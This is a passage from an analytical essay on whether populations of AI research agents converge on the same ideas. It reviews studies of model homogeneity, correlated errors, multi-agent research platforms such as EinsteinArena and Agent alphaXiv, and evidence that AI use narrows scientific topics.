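Different companies train on much of the same public text, so their base models start with similar probabilities. The companies may also distil from the same teacher models and collect preferences from raters with similar tastes. Sharpening then makes their models agree more often. In the gene example, it raises the chance that two models with the same base probabilities name the same gene from 30% to 49%.

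In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) observed something similar when they compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3, another open model. The average distance between the two models' answers fell from 0.252 after imitation training to 0.172 after preference training and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. This may not generalise, because they compared only two models.

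The best-known evidence that models from different companies give similar answers comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and reported 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each prompt 50 times. They measured the similarity of answers by the cosine between their embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a prompt was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight models on average.

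The answers repeat each other more than the shared prompt alone explains, but much less than these raw similarity scores suggest. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed part of the same data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that answers to the same prompt had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study the share was 61%, even with a sampling method intended to add variety.

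Across 43 of the original models, 90% of the metaphors for time compared it to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people have used this metaphor since Heraclitus. They also found that time was among the least diverse of the twelve topics they tested. Neither study measured how often people choose the river metaphor today.

Another way to compare models is by their mistakes, since two accurate models will agree on most correct answers anyway. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this with multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

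Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A value of zero means that two models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracy would. The study found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Kim and colleagues also found more agreement among more accurate models, including those from different companies.

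Both studies assume that independent models would spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. But some wrong options are more tempting than others, even to unrelated people. If the answer key is wrong, two models that answer correctly will also appear to make the same mistake. These factors don't easily explain the extra agreement that Kim and colleagues found between models from the same company or with the same architecture. In one case, models from Google and Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

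Forecasting resembles judging which research will succeed, because in both cases nobody knows the answer yet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 yes-or-no questions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters make unrelated guesses centred on 50%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.8.

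### What the agent's software adds

An agent's software, or *scaffold*, can make agents converge even if the model's ideas are varied. Suppose a model names each of the four genes equally often. Each agent lists ten candidates, asks a judge model to rank them and keeps the top one. If the judge always puts gene A first, an agent picks A unless it is missing from all ten candidates, so the probability of picking A is

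1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94.

With only one candidate, it would be 0.25. Under greedy ranking, generating more candidates to find a better idea makes the agents' final choices more alike. The effect is weaker if the judge's rankings vary from run to run.

Shared retrieval can make agents' ideas converge earlier in the process. If twelve agents send the same query to the same search tool, and the scaffold passes on only the first five papers, all twelve compare research directions using the same five papers. A tool that ranks papers by citations would push them further towards popular topics. Both effects follow from how such scaffolds work, but their size in practice is an open question.

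Using a judge from a different company may help less than designers expect. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without showing them the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of AI judge. Several judges could therefore reject a research agent's unusual idea for the same reason.

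### Why random sampling doesn't solve this

Developers can make a model's output more random by raising its *temperature*, T, which changes each probability p to one proportional to p^(1/T). In the gene example, a temperature of 3 would undo the sharpening and restore the probabilities to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

A model applies temperature to every token, not to whole ideas. A temperature high enough to change which gene the model proposes studying may also make the rest of the proposal incoherent. Once the model has named gene A in its first sentence, later randomness mostly affects how it describes the work on that gene.

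Some preferences are also too strong to overcome by raising the temperature. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts for which a model should choose every option equally often. More than 94% of calls gave the same option. In some cases the log-odds in its favour exceeded 14, or about 1.2 million to one. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

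KQED describes a simpler example. Jiang set the temperature to its maximum and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for stories about an adventurous toad. The toad was still called Ziggy or Pip, and the stories kept including a hungry hawk and mushrooms.

Different wording is poor evidence of different ideas. In the Olmo 3 study, a measure of varied wording in Think's stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during post-training, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Twelve research proposals can have different titles, datasets and statistical methods and still all be based on the judgment that gene A is the most promising. Changing that judgment requires different information or a different way of choosing, such as Zhang and colleagues' method of asking a model for several answers with their probabilities.

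### What remains unsettled

Training doesn't always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that outputs can be more varied than the examples they are meant to match, depending on the model and dataset.

It's also unclear whether models from different companies are becoming more alike. Qiu and colleagues compared five model families from 2024 to 2026 using 25 measures. Individual models became more repetitive on most of the measures that changed, but different models grew further apart on most of them. But many of the measures concern style, such as how an answer ends, and the measures of meaning gave conflicting results. The distance between whole answers from different models fell by 10%, while the distance measured sentence by sentence, which matched human judgments of meaning better, rose by 9.6%.

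The effect of longer reasoning is uncertain too. Reasoning models were the more varied group in Bao and colleagues' study of hypotheses, but when Karouzos and colleagues prevented Think from reasoning, the variety of its answers generally didn't change. This suggests that the reasoning step itself didn't cause Think's narrow range, although they tested only small models and removed reasoning rather than extending it.

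In principle, longer reasoning could make a model's ideas more varied or more alike. It gives small random differences more time to grow into different ideas. It also gives the model time to list several ideas, compare them and choose the one it rates highest, which would have the same effect as greedy ranking by a shared judge.

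## What happens when the agents read and answer one another?

Most of the agents described so far worked alone, so their ideas could converge only because of what they shared from the start. Agents that read one another's work can avoid repeating it and build on it. But they can also lead one another to abandon a good direction, even if they all report their results honestly and reason well from them.

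### How good communication can end a search too early

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated groups of scientists choosing between two methods. The scientists know how often the old method works, but not whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every scientist uses the method they currently think is better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. Only scientists who use the new method produce evidence about it.

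In some groups, everyone saw all the results, while in others each scientist saw only a few, such as those of two neighbours in a ring. When the new method really was better, fully connected groups reached agreement faster but were more likely to agree on the old one. In these groups, everyone sees an unlucky run of results from the new method at once, and if they all go back to the old method, nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. In a ring, scientists further away haven't seen the bad results and keep testing, and their later successes can persuade neighbours who gave up on the new method to return to it.

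Unlike people in an information cascade, the scientists in Zollman's model do share their evidence. The trouble is that they stop collecting it.

In a simplified example, twelve researchers know that method A works half the time. Method B actually works 60% of the time, but they know only that its success rate is either 60% or 40%, and they all start with odds of 1.2 to 1 that it is 60%. Each success with B multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Researchers keep trying B as long as the odds favour it.

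| Trials and sharing | Chance that all twelve abandon B | Average share who keep using B |
|---|---|---|
| One trial each per round, all results shared | 25% | 75% |
| One trial each per round, nothing shared | 0.8% | 33% |
| Ten trials each per round, all results shared | 1% | 99% |
| Ten trials each per round, nothing shared | Almost 0 | 73% |
| One trial each per round, all results shared, but all twelve always get the same result | 67% | 33% |

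When each researcher runs one trial, sharing more than doubles the number who end up using the better method, B, but it also makes it about thirty times as likely that nobody does. If one researcher's success with B will eventually convince everyone else, keeping at least one researcher on B matters more than increasing the number who use it now.

Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) applies this reasoning to stomach ulcers. Some doctors had suspected a bacterial cause, but a study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomachs of more than a thousand patients, and most researchers dropped the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s, and they were right. Zollman found that a neglected method survives longer when scientists communicate less or start with strong, differing beliefs. Either helped alone, but with both, the scientists disagreed for so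 long that they failed to settle on the better method. He concluded that diversity should last only as long as the question is open.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) tested how widely the result holds in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* They varied the size of the group, the number of trials per round and the difference in quality between the methods. Sparse networks did better only when the problem was hard, meaning that the methods were almost equally good, the scientists had little data and the group was small. In other cases, extra communication was harmless or helpful. They concluded that cutting communication would be bad advice for real scientists, who seldom know whether they face one of the hard cases.

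The example shows the same pattern. When each agent runs ten trials per round, the chance that a fully connected group abandons B falls from 25% to 1%, and sharing is clearly the better policy.

Large populations of AI agents can run many trials when a trial is only a computation, but these trials may add little evidence if the agents are copies of one model and repeat one another's attempts. If all twelve researchers get the same result in every round, their twelve trials provide only as much evidence as one, and the group abandons the better method two times in three. Copies also start with the same beliefs, so they lack the differences of opinion that, in Zollman's second model, can keep a method in use. A population of ten thousand copies could therefore behave like a small group facing a hard problem.

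### Groups that discuss their ideas

The scientists in Zollman's model learn from trials, but agents can also influence one another before anyone has run an experiment, by discussing what to propose. Chen and colleagues studied this in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics. In each session, several agents with assigned personas held a discussion, and an editor turned it into one proposal. They ran 50 separate sessions per topic in each setting.

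The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, the effective number of distinct proposals. Of five arrangements, groups of early-career personas with no senior member scored highest (8.08) and interdisciplinary groups of experts scored lowest (4.65). The low score is surprising, because a designer who wanted varied ideas might well start with experts from different fields. Proposals from groups with a senior leader were about as tightly clustered as those from groups with no assigned roles.

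When the agents discussed as equals, senior personas produced more varied proposals than junior ones, so junior personas are not simply more original. Chen and colleagues therefore blame the combination of expertise and hierarchy. They think the other agents tend to agree with an authoritative agent and treat that agreement as a sign that the idea is correct.

The junior groups' proposals were more varied than the interdisciplinary groups' but scored lower for overall quality, at 7.88 out of 10 compared with 8.50. They did score highest for workability. The judge was DeepSeek-V3, the same model that wrote most of the proposals, so it may have favoured conventional ideas. Human experts checked the measures of diversity but not the quality scores. If the scores are right, an organisation that will fund only one proposal might prefer the interdisciplinary groups, while one that needs ten different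 proposals would probably do better with the junior groups.

Larger groups added little to the range of proposals. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the Vendi score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, mostly because each group writes one proposal however many members it has. The score per agent would have fallen to 0.44 if the extra members had made no difference. Multiplying the per-agent scores by group size shows that the total score rose from about 3.1 to 3.3, a gain of about 6% with more than twice as many agents.

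The format of the discussion also mattered. Groups whose agents wrote down their ideas before reading anyone else's started with more diversity than groups in ordinary open discussion. When agents split into subgroups, their diversity recovered midway through, and they kept up more serious criticism in the later rounds. Chen and colleagues conclude that dense communication makes agents converge too early. But the formats did not help every model. Subgroups seemed to reduce diversity with the reasoning model o1-mini, though that comparison did not hold the personas constant. GPT-5.1's proposals stayed within a narrow range under every format tested, which suggests that its learned prior limited them more than the conversation did.

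The narrowing would be hard to notice from a single discussion. Within a session, the ideas spread out over successive rounds even as the group's general direction settled. The loss of variety appeared only when the researchers compared the 50 separate sessions on the same topic, many of which had ended in much the same place.

These findings concern proposals that nobody carried out, and the main experiments covered only AI research. The central comparison is between different kinds of conversation, so it cannot show how the groups would have compared with agents that never talked.

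### Agents with a shared archive

A system in which agents could see what others had already found produced a more favourable result. In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2025) gave 16 agents a large public collection of cancer data and asked for new, well-supported and significant findings, without specifying a question. The agents all ran on GPT-4o but had different expertise and working styles, such as preferring to explore or to refine earlier results.

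In each of 40 rounds, every agent led one investigation and could invite others to help. Other agents reviewed the reports, and the better half went into an archive that all the agents could search. For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran the same agents with the same computing budget but without the archive or any way to find collaborators, so each could draw only on its own past work.

Almost half of the isolated agents' top findings overlapped substantially, so the researchers had to remove near-duplicates to get 25 different ones. The connected agents' top 25 contained no duplicates. The isolated agents concentrated on a few genes and drifted towards the same areas over time, while the connected agents covered more genes. An expert also rated the connected agents' findings as more novel and of higher quality.

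This is close to the situation in the crowding argument, and it shows copies converging without any contact, even when they had different personas. Communication helped, apparently because an agent that found a gene already in the archive had a reason to study another one or to take the existing result further. In one case, an agent extended another agent's finding about two genes into a broader hypothesis about how kidney cancer cells die. Scientists later independently published part of that hypothesis.

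But the comparison may overstate how much the agents changed their behaviour, because part of the difference could come from the review process. A full run produces 640 reports, and the researchers compared only the 25 that scored highest. Reviewers scored originality, and in the connected system they could check a report against the archive. Duplicates there would score low and drop out of the top 25, even if the agents had written many. The evidence also comes from one expert's ratings, an old model and a small population.

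*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) also gives agents a shared archive, a preprint server on which separate agent laboratories could post reports and retrieve one another's. Schmidgall and Moor asked the laboratories to develop better ways of prompting language models to reason. A later paper on collaboration between agents cautiously describes the outcome as possible improvements on benchmarks. Benchmark scores can show that agents build usefully on earlier reports, but not whether they are exploring more approaches or all improving the same one.

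### Working on one problem in public

The later paper, *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), describes EinsteinArena, a website where anyone's agents can work on open mathematical problems. Each problem has a public program that checks and scores solutions, a leaderboard, the best solutions so far and a discussion board. By May 2026, two months after the launch, agents had set new records on 11 of the 15 problems.

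The clearest example is the kissing number in 11 dimensions, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. The best known construction had 582 spheres for about forty years, then 592, and then 593 from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. Agents on EinsteinArena set out to fit 594, and the score measured how much the spheres still overlapped.

One agent found an arrangement with an overlap of 0.156. Several others spent a long time making small improvements to it, but the overlap stayed far from zero. Another agent then found a different arrangement with an overlap of only 0.0119. The others switched to that one and reduced the overlap further, and then an agent called KawaiiCorgi found a more efficient way to optimise it. KawaiiCorgi also noticed that the numbers describing the spheres' positions relative to one another were close to whole numbers,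 and rounded them to get an exact solution. Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend the method to 604 spheres. According to *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026), a second multi-agent environment, called The Station, also reported 604.

Copying the leader was wasteful while the leader was at a dead end, but very productive once someone had found a better arrangement. The agents could switch quickly because they could see from the score at once that the new arrangement was better. In cancer research, an agent with the better hypothesis might need years of experiments to show it. The agents on EinsteinArena also came from different developers and could run on different models, so they weren't all copies of one another.

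Bianchi and colleagues say that the largest gains came from interaction between agents. The history of the kissing-number solution supports this for that one problem, but they did not compare the interacting agents with isolated agents given the same computing budget. They also warn that a public leaderboard may encourage agents to pursue quick score gains and avoid promising directions that take longer to produce results.

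### A research community of agents

The largest experiment of this kind so far is Agent alphaXiv, which ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026. The discussion platform alphaXiv organised it, and 35 human-run laboratories took part. Their agents wrote 936 manuscripts, posted them on a shared server, reviewed one another's work and exchanged about 9,500 messages. The organisers' preprint, *A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), had not been peer reviewed when the press reported on it.

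Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026) puts the number of agents at 936, while Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) puts it at 900. Since there were also 936 manuscripts, the two counts may have been mixed up.

Humans chose the models, the budgets and the broad topics, and the agents came up with hypotheses and experiments within them. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* that the organisers found agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests. The largest research thread, on how models can keep learning without forgetting, had 125 core studies, or about 13% of the total. Laboratories with similar interests may have assigned the agents similar topics, so the agents didn't necessarily cause this concentration.

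The organisers compared 202 of the manuscripts with similar human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models scored the papers out of 10 with authorship hidden.

| Average score | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The gaps in novelty and significance are small, and a model's rating of either is weak evidence. Maier reports that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. He also reports that all 21 text-only judges the organisers tested failed a basic check using text with scrambled words.

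A comparison of the agents' 125 studies on continual learning with 166 human conference papers found a much larger difference. Some 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. Part of this gap is due to selection, because the human papers had all passed reviewers who tend to expect something new, while nobody had filtered the agents' studies that way.

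The most direct finding on communication comes from separate controlled trials in which some agents could see one another's scores. Maier says this made them crowd around an early leader instead of exploring. A large effect would support the worry about leaderboards, but his account doesn't include its size.

The agents also had a habit that could cause the failure in Zollman's model. In 68% of 552 abstracts that reported null results, they treated a statistically nonsignificant result as proof of no effect. A human reader might discount such a claim. But agents searching the archive for directions worth trying could accept it and abandon a direction because one small experiment had failed to support it, much as ulcer researchers gave up on bacteria. Sharing negative results is still valuable because it stops others from repeating real failures, but the archive needs to record the strength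 of the evidence as well as the conclusion.

CafeF's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, adds that the agents preferred to cite work from their own group. This could mean that several small communities are each repeating the same work. It could also be useful, because groups that pay little attention to one another are less likely to make the same mistake. CafeF also reports that the laboratories supplied the information on how much humans intervened, and that nobody has fully verified it.

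People struggle to read everything long before agents do. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a scope, access to the literature and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, draft papers and proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that they would need months to review all of this work. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but don't claim that all the work is new.

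Their main concern is this backlog, not overlap between agents. But a backlog can hide overlap, because two drafts that solve the same problem in different notation look like two results until somebody reads both. If the agents read one another's drafts, they might notice the overlap before the humans do.

### Learning from others without losing independence

Communication gives agents more evidence but makes their judgments less independent. The experiments suggest that the balance between these effects depends on what agents share and when.

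An agent that sees others' ideas before forming its own is likely to adjust to them, as in the open discussions that Chen and colleagues studied. An agent that consults an archive of finished work can use it to avoid repetition, as Liu and colleagues found. The two results are compatible if agents first propose ideas separately and then compare them. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a working system that does this. Agents that propose experiments do not see one another's proposals, and the final reviewers start with no context except the manuscript. Hiding the proposals prevents imitation, but copies of the same model can still have the same idea independently, so somebody still has to check for duplicates.

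Agents can apply the same principle to evidence. In the example with methods A and B, suppose the twelve researchers agree to run ten trials of B each before anyone looks at the results. The chance that they wrongly abandon B falls from 25% to 1%. But if B is the worse method, they can expect 12 fewer successes over those 120 trials than they would have had with A. That loss is small if a trial takes a few minutes of computation, but serious if each trial is a patient in a clinical trial.

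Whether agents crowd also depends on what they share. A report that someone has already tested gene A gives the others a reason to look elsewhere, unless they can improve on the test, while a high score for gene A attracts them to it. Following a score can quickly help all the agents benefit from one agent's discovery when the score is exact and immediate, as on EinsteinArena, but is likely to produce crowding when the score is a noisy early result or another model's opinion.

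## Has the use of AI already narrowed human science?

Scientists used AI tools for decades before anyone built research agents, so their papers may show whether AI has already narrowed research. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Nature*, January 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics than other papers.

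The study left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods themselves. To find the AI papers, Hao and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on papers from AI journals and conferences, then had it classify every paper by its title and abstract. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

Hao and colleagues define "AI" broadly. The most common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and principal component analysis, which summarises many variables with a few. Only 11.6% of the papers date from 2023 or later, which they call the generative AI era. Their results for those papers alone are in the same direction, but they describe this analysis as preliminary. A scientist who gets a research idea from a chatbot but doesn't mention the chatbot in the abstract counts as a non-user.

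### Do scientists gain from using AI?

On average, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI took 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 years for those who didn't.

Much of this gap probably reflects the study's definition of an AI user as anyone who has published an AI paper. If 0.75% of papers used AI at random, a scientist with 100 papers would have a 53% chance of qualifying, compared with 7% for a scientist with ten. Prolific scientists would then seem to benefit from AI even if it had no effect.

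The gap shrinks a lot when Hao and colleagues compare scientists with similar early careers. Those who began using AI in their third year had 24.45% more citations per year by their tenth year than those who never used it, and published 9.61% more papers. Even these figures may be too high, because scientists whose output rises later have more chances to publish an AI paper, which would remove them from the comparison group. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* reports that a study in *Science* of over two million preprints linked using language models with posting 36 to 60 percent more preprints.

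Even if AI did not cause the apparent gains, they could draw scientists towards topics that suit AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) points out that the indicators universities can count most easily are the ones that rise with AI use, and argues that the social value of research lies in other indicators, which do not rise with it.

### What the 4.63% measures

To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues converted each paper into an embedding of 768 numbers. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field, found the average position c of each set, and measured

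KE = max ‖p_i − c‖,

the distance from c to the farthest paper in the set. They call this *knowledge extent*. They repeated the draw 1,000 times, and the median was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over two hundred subfields.

The study compares two sets of papers and doesn't measure a change over time. UChicago Data Science Institute's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes AI adoption as shrinking the overall volume of topics studied, and the study's abstract uses similar words. But a random sample of 1,000 papers from the whole dataset would include only seven or eight AI papers, and moving those closer together would hardly affect the total range. AI could narrow science as a whole if scientists abandoned other topics to use it, but the study doesn't show what AI users would otherwise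 have worked on.

It is also hard to say whether 4.63% is a lot. Shrinking a circle's radius by that much reduces its area by 9%. Hao and colleagues need 135 dimensions to capture 90% of the variation between papers, and a ball in 135 dimensions would lose more than 99% of its volume from the same reduction in radius. Neither the 9% nor the 99% is the share of topics that scientists have neglected.

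Suppose for simplicity that 4.63% did mean fewer topics. Papers without AI are then spread at random over 1,000 topics, and papers with AI over 954. A thousand papers without AI would cover 632 topics on average. If AI raised output by 9.61%, the AI papers would cover 652. If it tripled output, they would cover 913, with an average of more than three papers on each. More output could therefore outweigh a small contraction in the range of topics, but it would also make each topic more crowded.

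A more basic problem with the measure is that papers that share a method also share vocabulary. A geology paper on earthquakes and another on fossils may both describe training a neural network on images, which would bring their embeddings closer together. Papers that use electron microscopes might also cover a narrower range than papers in general. Hao and colleagues compared AI with nanotechnology when they studied citations, and a similar comparison of knowledge extent would help show whether AI is unusual.

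### Do researchers overlook one another's work?

Hao and colleagues also looked at how often papers that cite the same work cite one another. If n papers cite it and k pairs of them are linked by a citation, *follow-on engagement* is

2k / (n(n − 1)).

Ten papers form 45 pairs, so if nine of them are linked, engagement is 20%. Engagement was 22% lower among papers citing AI work, which would leave about seven linked pairs in this example.

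Hao and colleagues see these papers as "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular topic without building on one another's work. That would be a serious form of crowding, since scientists unaware of one another are likely to duplicate work. But papers can also engage little with one another because they address different questions. A biologist and a materials scientist who use the same AI method have little reason to cite each other.

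The study's other results give some support to this second reading. Papers that cited an AI paper spread 3.46% further from it than papers citing other work spread from the work they cited. Among papers that cite the same work, pairs in which neither paper cited the other were typically 18.11% further apart than pairs in which one did.

The evidence for duplication is that the closest pairs without a citation link were 76.51% closer together than the closest linked pairs. But the sample contained about ten times as many unlinked pairs, so the closest of them would tend to be nearer even if citation were unrelated to similarity. A count of the unlinked pairs that duplicate each other would be stronger evidence.

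### The pull of data

Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards topics with plenty of data, which would be a form of the streetlight effect. Steven Salzberg made a similar point to Riddle (2026), comparing AI to a hammer whose owner goes looking for nails. He tells his students to start from problems they think are important.

A larger share of papers used AI in topics where titles and abstracts mentioned data more often. This correlation rose from 0.24 in the machine-learning era to 0.36 with deep learning and 0.43 with generative AI. AI use had almost no correlation with a topic's earlier citations or funding. This counts against the idea that AI users were simply moving to the most important topics, if citations are a fair guide to importance.

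However, a correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variation, and the word "data" is a crude guide to how much data a topic has. Hao and colleagues also divided topics into ten groups by data abundance and found that AI papers covered a narrower range within every group. This is evidence that the contraction is robust, as they argue, but it also means that the attraction of data-rich topics can't explain all of it. Shared vocabulary could explain a contraction that appears in every group.

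They acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

### What other studies find

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 227 million works in 46 fields. It uses a different classifier, which separates papers that use AI as a method from those that only mention it. The papers using AI were concentrated in fewer topics, with strong ties to computer science. This is useful confirmation, although both studies use the same database, OpenAlex. Bao and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the *Nature* study, found that the range of ideas in medicine first grew and then contracted after ChatGPT's release.

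Individually, AI papers look more original than other papers. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, studied more than a million publications and counted a paper as creative if it was novel and highly cited. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth on this measure. Papers that applied existing AI models mostly gained by combining familiar knowledge in new ways, while papers that adapted AI to a particular problem were more likely to introduce new terms.

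This doesn't contradict the narrowing, because a hundred papers that each apply a neural network to a different type of rock could all count as new combinations and still resemble one another. AI papers' extra citations also raise their creativity scores. Castro-Torres and colleagues call that citation advantage unwarranted and note that AI papers are retracted more often.

Grant proposals may be better evidence of what scientists choose to study, because scientists write them before doing the research. Ding, Lawson and Shapira cite evidence that AI-assisted proposals to the US National Institutes of Health were more likely to win funding but less distinct from earlier research. If so, funders may be rewarding scientists for proposing more similar research.

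### A simulation with a common AI

A simulation can compare scientific communities that differ only in their access to AI, whereas published papers can't show how the same scientists would have done without it. *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 researchers looking for the best approach to a problem.

An approach consists of 20 yes-or-no choices about beliefs, tools and practices, so there are 1,048,576 possible approaches. The *landscape* assigns each one a score. The effect of any choice depends on five others, much as a new assay may help only with the right samples. The landscape is therefore rugged, with many peaks where no single change improves the score even though a better approach exists elsewhere.

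In each round, a researcher has a 25% chance of looking at colleagues' approaches and copying the best one if it beats their own. Otherwise, they test a change to one choice at random. Some researchers can also ask an AI about four of the 20 choices, and they take its advice only if it raises their score.

O'Brien and colleagues compared two kinds of AI. The common AI passes on the four choices made by a top performer. The personalised AI tries all 16 combinations of the four choices and recommends the one that works best with the researcher's other 16 choices. In a mixed community, half the researchers have the personalised AI.

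They also varied what asking the AI replaces. Researchers who use it to digest the literature ask it instead of copying a colleague, while those who use it to analyse complex data ask it instead of exploring alone.

| What a query replaces | AI used on 25% of those occasions | AI used on 75% of those occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a colleague | Personalised AI does best | Mixed community does best, while personalised AI settles on a poorer approach |
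| Exploring alone | Personalised AI does best, just ahead of the mixed community | Mixed community does best, followed by no AI and then personalised AI |

When queries replaced exploration, the common AI always did worst. It made researchers' approaches similar too early. Later, its advice was often useless, because four choices that suit the leader may not suit someone whose other 16 choices are different. Researchers increasingly rejected the advice and lost a turn.

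The personalised AI kept approaches more varied when researchers used it rarely, but it eventually stopped helping. Once a researcher has the best combination of the four choices, asking the AI again doesn't help until one of the other 16 changes. When queries replace exploration, raising the query rate from 25% to 75% cuts the share of rounds spent exploring alone from 56% to 19%, so those other choices change less often. The mixed community avoids this because half of its members keep exploring and the rest can copy what they find.

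More frequent queries did help users of the personalised AI on a more rugged landscape, where each choice depends on ten others. O'Brien and colleagues think the advice stays useful for longer there because similar approaches differ more in their scores.

Some of the personalised AI's advantage may come from better searching rather than from personalisation, though. It searches 16 combinations using their true scores, while the common AI only repeats what someone has already found. Real personalised assistants also adapt to the user's opinions as well as to the problem. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) warns that this can reinforce a researcher's existing views. Such an assistant might keep researchers different from one another while making each of them less willing to change direction.

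### From scientists who use AI to populations of agents

People who don't use AI protect variety in both the publication data and the simulation. More than 99% of the papers that Hao and colleagues studied fell outside their AI group, and the mixed community did best at high query rates because half of its members explored without AI. A population made up only of agents has no equivalent group of non-users unless its designers create one, so it could narrow more than human science has, though neither study gives a way to estimate how much more.

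Agents may also favor data-rich topics more than human scientists do. A scientist whose topic lacks data can run an experiment or do fieldwork, whereas an agent with only a computer has to use what others have collected. Access to an automated laboratory would weaken this constraint.

The simulation omits the main cause in the crowding argument, a shared learned prior. Its common AI instead spreads approaches that have already scored well, much like a leaderboard. The simulated researchers also start at random points and disagree on half of their choices on average, while copies of one model would probably start much closer together. These differences make the results too favorable to agents. But the simulation overstates the time agents lose by asking for advice, since a software agent can ask and explore in the same minute.

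More capable AI might reverse the trend. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes theoretical models by Gans in which moderately capable AI makes it easier to work in well-understood areas, so scientists do more incremental research. They turn to more novel work only when the AI is capable enough. If Gans is right, decades of papers that used support vector machines and neural networks are a poor guide to what much more capable research agents will choose to study.

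## When is convergence harmful, and when is it correct?

A hundred engineers who all refuse to work on perpetual motion share an expectation that is almost certainly right, and it saves them a lot of wasted effort. Copies of a model might also agree for good reasons. Whether their convergence does harm depends on how accurate their shared ranking of research ideas is and on what extra agents can still contribute.

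### The case for concentrating agents

If the learned prior is accurate, diversifying moves agents from the best direction to worse ones. Some directions also need many agents, like the methods in Kitcher's model that achieve little below a critical mass of workers, and spreading agents thinly over these directions would waste most of the effort.

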